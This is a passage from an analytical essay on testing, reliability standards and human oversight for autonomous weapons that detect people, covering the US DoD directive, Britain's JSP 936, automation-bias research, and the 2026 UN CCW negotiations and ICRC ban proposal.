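Under the directive, a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. A test in which actors walk upright and follow a script is inadequate by that standard, because the Marines took only a day to think of somersaults and a cardboard box as countermeasures. The weapon must also be robust enough to make failures rare and limit the harm they do. Testing must be stricter where an unintended attack would have worse consequences.

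None of this sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum share of mistaken targets, so two programmes with very different evidence could both claim to have demonstrated appropriate reliability. Suppose one stages 30 encounters with surrendering soldiers and the other stages 3,000, and neither weapon makes a mistake. By the rule of three, the first weapon might still aim at up to about 1 in 10 surrendering soldiers, and the second at up to about 1 in 1,000.

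A required number would make that difference visible. It would also make the standard harder to lower quietly when a weapon is urgently needed in a war, because an official would have to sign a document changing the number. Civil regulators already set measurable requirements for some machines that can kill people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) pointed out that industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars contain stringent requirements on reliability, human supervision and operating limits.

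However, there are good reasons not to write a single number into the directive. A detection rate is the wrong measure for a weapon, because software that marked every person in view as a target would detect 100 per cent of the enemy. A limit on mistaken targets would be better, but its effect would depend on who was present. In the earlier example of a town with 50 fighters and 950 other people, software that judged 95 per cent of people correctly produced as many wrong targets as right ones.

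A fixed figure can also distort development, because a manufacturer whose software must pass a test with standing dummies will tune it for standing dummies. Commanders might treat a pass as permission to fire, although the law requires them to verify each target regardless of the average error rate. An enemy who learned the figure and its test conditions would know where to look for weaknesses, though the Pentagon could keep the details secret.

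These objections apply more to a single figure for all weapons than to figures in general. The Pentagon could require each programme to set its own limits before testing and state the conditions they apply to. For example, a programme might promise to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that within 300 metres in daylight its software marks no more than 1 in 1,000 people with raised hands as targets. It would set separate limits for people lying down and people partly hidden. The senior officials could still decide that 1 in 1,000 was too many, but if they approved the weapon, they would know what limit they were accepting.

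Anthropic also cited reliability in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The dispute concerned general AI models such as Claude, not person detectors.

### Who tests the weapon, and how often

DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, is the Pentagon's guide to operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In an operational test, ordinary troops use the system in conditions close to combat. Using ordinary troops matters when testing a person detector because the results at Aberdeen depended heavily on who pointed and zoomed the camera.

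An independent office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests. For major programmes, US law requires the director to report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm the system is effective and suitable for combat. Small purchases, such as the 14 CODiAQ robots, are well below the size that triggers this requirement automatically.

A rating of "effective and suitable" is too coarse for a detector. A useful report would also state how many people the robot encountered, how many it missed, and how many objects or protected people it marked as targets. It would break these figures down by posture, range, light and cover, and give the software version and confidence threshold. It would also record each time an operator corrected the software.

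In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely, because the armed services have their own test organisations, but these belong to the services that want the weapons. A smaller office also has fewer specialists who can question a service's conclusions.

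A Senate proposal would create a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the command would test weapons that it was also responsible for getting into service. Hegseth announced a similar Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems by the 2028 financial year.

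The directive requires regression testing after a software update, which repeats earlier tests to check that the new version has not damaged critical safety features. A weapon also needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures fundamentally affect how it performs.

Engineers can often work out which functions a change to ordinary software affects, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to almost any image. A version that is better at finding crouching soldiers might be worse at recognising raised hands. Checking each version against a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take one test team about six weeks, the same as for the supply vehicle. If the developers release a new version every month, the team will never finish testing one before the next replaces it.

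Armies could release updates less often, or replay a large library of recorded encounters through each new version and restage only the most dangerous ones. The replays would take hours instead of weeks. But they can't show how the robot would have behaved if it had noticed someone earlier and stopped, because the recording doesn't change in response to the robot's decisions.

According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon memorandum on anti-drone weapons bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That is reasonable for unchanged equipment, but if the Pentagon applied the same rule to weapons aimed at people, it should count a retrained detector as a material change until tests showed otherwise.

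### Britain's policy and the duty to review weapons

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, and requires teams to assess and manage the risks over a system's whole life. A senior officer in each part of the ministry is responsible for making sure they do. Reliability is one of the ministry's five principles for AI, but the policy does not set a general detection rate that systems must meet.

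JSP 936 is broader than the American directive because it applies whether or not the software controls a weapon, and regardless of who selects the target. It would cover the detector on an unarmed supply vehicle, and software that only suggests targets to an operator. The American directive is more specific about weapons and names the officials who must approve the riskiest ones.

Britain is also legally required to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reminded governments of this duty in March, when a draft UN text appeared to treat such reviews as additional to their legal obligations. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews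 its weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers can largely judge a rifle without considering where soldiers will use it, but an autonomous gun's software may be acceptable against vehicles in a desert and unlawful against people in a village. The lawyers reviewing an autonomous gun therefore need its test results and operating envelope, and should approve it only for the conditions tested. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

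The American memorandum on anti-drone weapons sets a general target of 10 days for a legal review, starting when the necessary information arrives. That may be enough time to read a good test report, but it would not be enough to discover that nobody had tested the weapon on people lying down.

### What an operator needs to see

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the operator can see enough to disagree with the software. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For an armed ground robot, the display should show the whole scene, not just a cropped picture of the target. It should also show known friendly positions, areas the cameras cannot see, and the age of the image, since someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 7 metres in five seconds.

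The operator also needs time. Let n be the number of robots, r the reports each one sends per hour, and t the seconds needed to judge a report. The share of the operator's time that this takes is

U = nrt / 3,600

Suppose an operator supervises six robots that each send 40 reports an hour, and judging each report takes 20 seconds. U is then 1.33, because each hour's reports take 80 minutes to judge. The operator must either fall behind or rush, and has no time left to look at anything the software did not report. With three robots, judging the reports takes 40 minutes of each hour. An army could also reduce the number of reports by raising the confidence threshold, but the robots would then miss more people.

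Time pressure contributed to a mistake during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that its software had classified as an enemy missile, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A robot's operator also has a camera picture, which should make mistakes easier to notice, but only if the operator studies it.

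### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, even when better information is available. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not report it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors. They had 80 students watch several gauges in a simulated flying task and respond to certain readings. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when a response was needed. The researchers designed the aid to be usually right but sometimes silent or wrong, and told the students that the gauges were always correct.

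On events the aid failed to report, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, most students followed the recommendation.

The participants were students with little at stake, and their task, reading a gauge, is much easier than finding a soldier in grass. Trained operators might do better, though the Patriot crew also had training. Comparing the two groups is still informative because they faced the same events and differed only in whether they had the aid.

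In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull asked participants to search a simulated landscape for hidden targets. In some trials, a display showed them where to look. The cues helped them find the targets they expected but made them more likely to overlook unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene. Someone using such a display could similarly overlook a civilian standing near a marked soldier.

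### Why approval catches only one kind of error

The number of false targets that approval removes depends on how carefully the operator checks. In the earlier example of the town, the software flagged 47.5 fighters and 47.5 protected people. If the operator approves all the fighters and rejects 90 per cent of the protected people, 4.75 protected people remain, or about 9 per cent of those approved. If the operator is rushed and rejects only half, 23.75 remain, or a third of those approved. Approval reduces the harm in both cases, but even a careful operator does not fully make up for poor software.

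A person the software has missed, such as a child lying beside the target, never comes up for approval, so the operator has to find that person unprompted. Let m be the share of bystanders the software misses, a the share of those that an operator with the software also overlooks, and u the share of all bystanders that an operator without the software would overlook. If the operator notices everyone the software marks, the software reduces the number of overlooked bystanders only when

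m × a < u

Skitka and colleagues' results give a = 0.41 and u = 0.03, so the software would help only if it missed fewer than about 7 per cent of bystanders.

| Software's miss rate | Bystanders overlooked per 1,000, with the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 30 |
| 5% | 21 | 30 |
| 10% | 41 | 30 |
| 20% | 82 | 30 |

The student results stand in for data on soldiers, and operators working without help in real terrain would miss more than 3 per cent of the people they were searching for. People whom the software misses are probably also harder for a human to see. But the table shows that adding a detector can make bystanders less safe even when it finds nine out of ten of them, because the operator searches less carefully.

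An army could measure this in training exercises by placing bystanders where the software is known to miss them and counting how many the operators find with and without its boxes on the screen. It could also insert false targets and record how often operators approve them. If the boxes made operators less observant, the display could hide the boxes for the first few seconds, or a second soldier could watch the picture without boxes. The first remedy would take more time and the second more people, and the robots were supposed to save both.

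### When the radio link fails

An operator who has lost contact with a robot cannot approve or stop an attack. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform may not select and attack new targets by itself if communications weaken or fail, including from jamming.

If the link to the operator fails, the weapon may still attack a target that the operator had already selected. This is necessary for a missile in flight, which nobody can pause. It is riskier for a machine gun on a ground robot, because the target may drop his rifle just after the link fails. An army could adopt a stricter rule, under which any approval ends as soon as the link fails.

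A robot with a human on the loop needs its own rule, because it can fire without approval and could keep firing after losing its only supervisor. The directive requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions. If the link is down, nobody can answer that request, so the safest response is to hold fire and keep recording from its cameras.

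That response lets an enemy stop the gun from firing by using a jammer, as Ukraine's soldiers know well. If the robot protects an occupied trench, the army needs another way to stop attackers. Soldiers nearby could control the robot through a cable or a separate short-range radio, or use their own weapons when an alarm signals that the link is lost. These measures seem better than letting the software fire on its own, because jamming is most likely during an attack, when the scene is also most confusing.

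### The draft text at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Since 2024, a group of government experts has worked on a draft of possible rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates.

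An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would ban attacks on civilians by autonomous weapons and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also calls on states not to make or acquire weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, except for a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the version that the experts discussed in August 2026 would require states to test weapons in realistic and variable surroundings, and to make sure that the functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets were "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft also prohibits using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the requirement that such weapons be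 predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The word "adequately" leaves the same gap as "appropriate" does in the American directive. The ban on unpredictable effects could have more force in practice, because a state that had never tested its detector on people lying in grass would struggle to show that it could anticipate what the weapon would do in grass.

### The Red Cross proposal on human targets

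The ICRC wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", and any others whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that causes a weapon to attack. ICRC (2026) argues that a user who relies on such a profile cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

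The ban would forbid an automatic mode like the one DoDAAM built for the Super aEgis II, even in a closed border zone. It would still allow an operator to select a person and fire a remotely controlled gun. Armies could also use person detectors to prevent attacks, for instance by making an autonomous anti-tank weapon hold fire when somebody is standing beside the tank. In that role, a false alarm would prevent a shot at the tank but would not kill anyone, so engineers could set the confidence threshold very low.

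The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify them.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier versions of the UN text contained this limit, but the August 2026 draft dropped it. That draft also did not ban targeting people. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for starting negotiations.

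The proposal fits the evidence on detection fairly well. A tank looks much the same whoever is inside it, while a person's legal status can depend on a raised hand or a wound that a camera may not show. The main objection is that a ban would apply even if software became better than soldiers at telling attackers from people surrendering. Arkin would presumably want to leave that possibility open, perhaps with a moratorium instead of a permanent ban.

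Enforcement would also be difficult, because the difference between a remotely fired gun and an automatic one may be a software setting. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the successful ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed before armies had used them widely, but an inspector can recognise a blinding laser from its hardware. A manufacturer could also claim that its weapon targeted rifles and not the people holding them. The words "represents one or more persons" would probably cover that case, though negotiators would do well to say so explicitly.

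### The November 2026 review conference

Support for new law is broad. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready by August 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Before the Geneva review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

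The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The laws of war do already prohibit attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, whatever the weapon. But existing law sets no standard for how well a machine must recognise those people before an army may switch it on, and supporters of a treaty want rules on that.

The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed making the future instrument binding.

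Early on 21 November, the parties settled on a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. ABC Color calls this the opening of formal negotiations, but the other accounts describe a weaker mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, since the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

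The experts could use the two years to make "adequately reliable" more precise without agreeing on a single figure for every weapon. They could require each state to record its weapons' error rates for civilians, wounded soldiers and people who surrender, and the number and conditions of the trials. Governments would probably refuse to publish those records, but weapons reviewers and military investigators could still check them.
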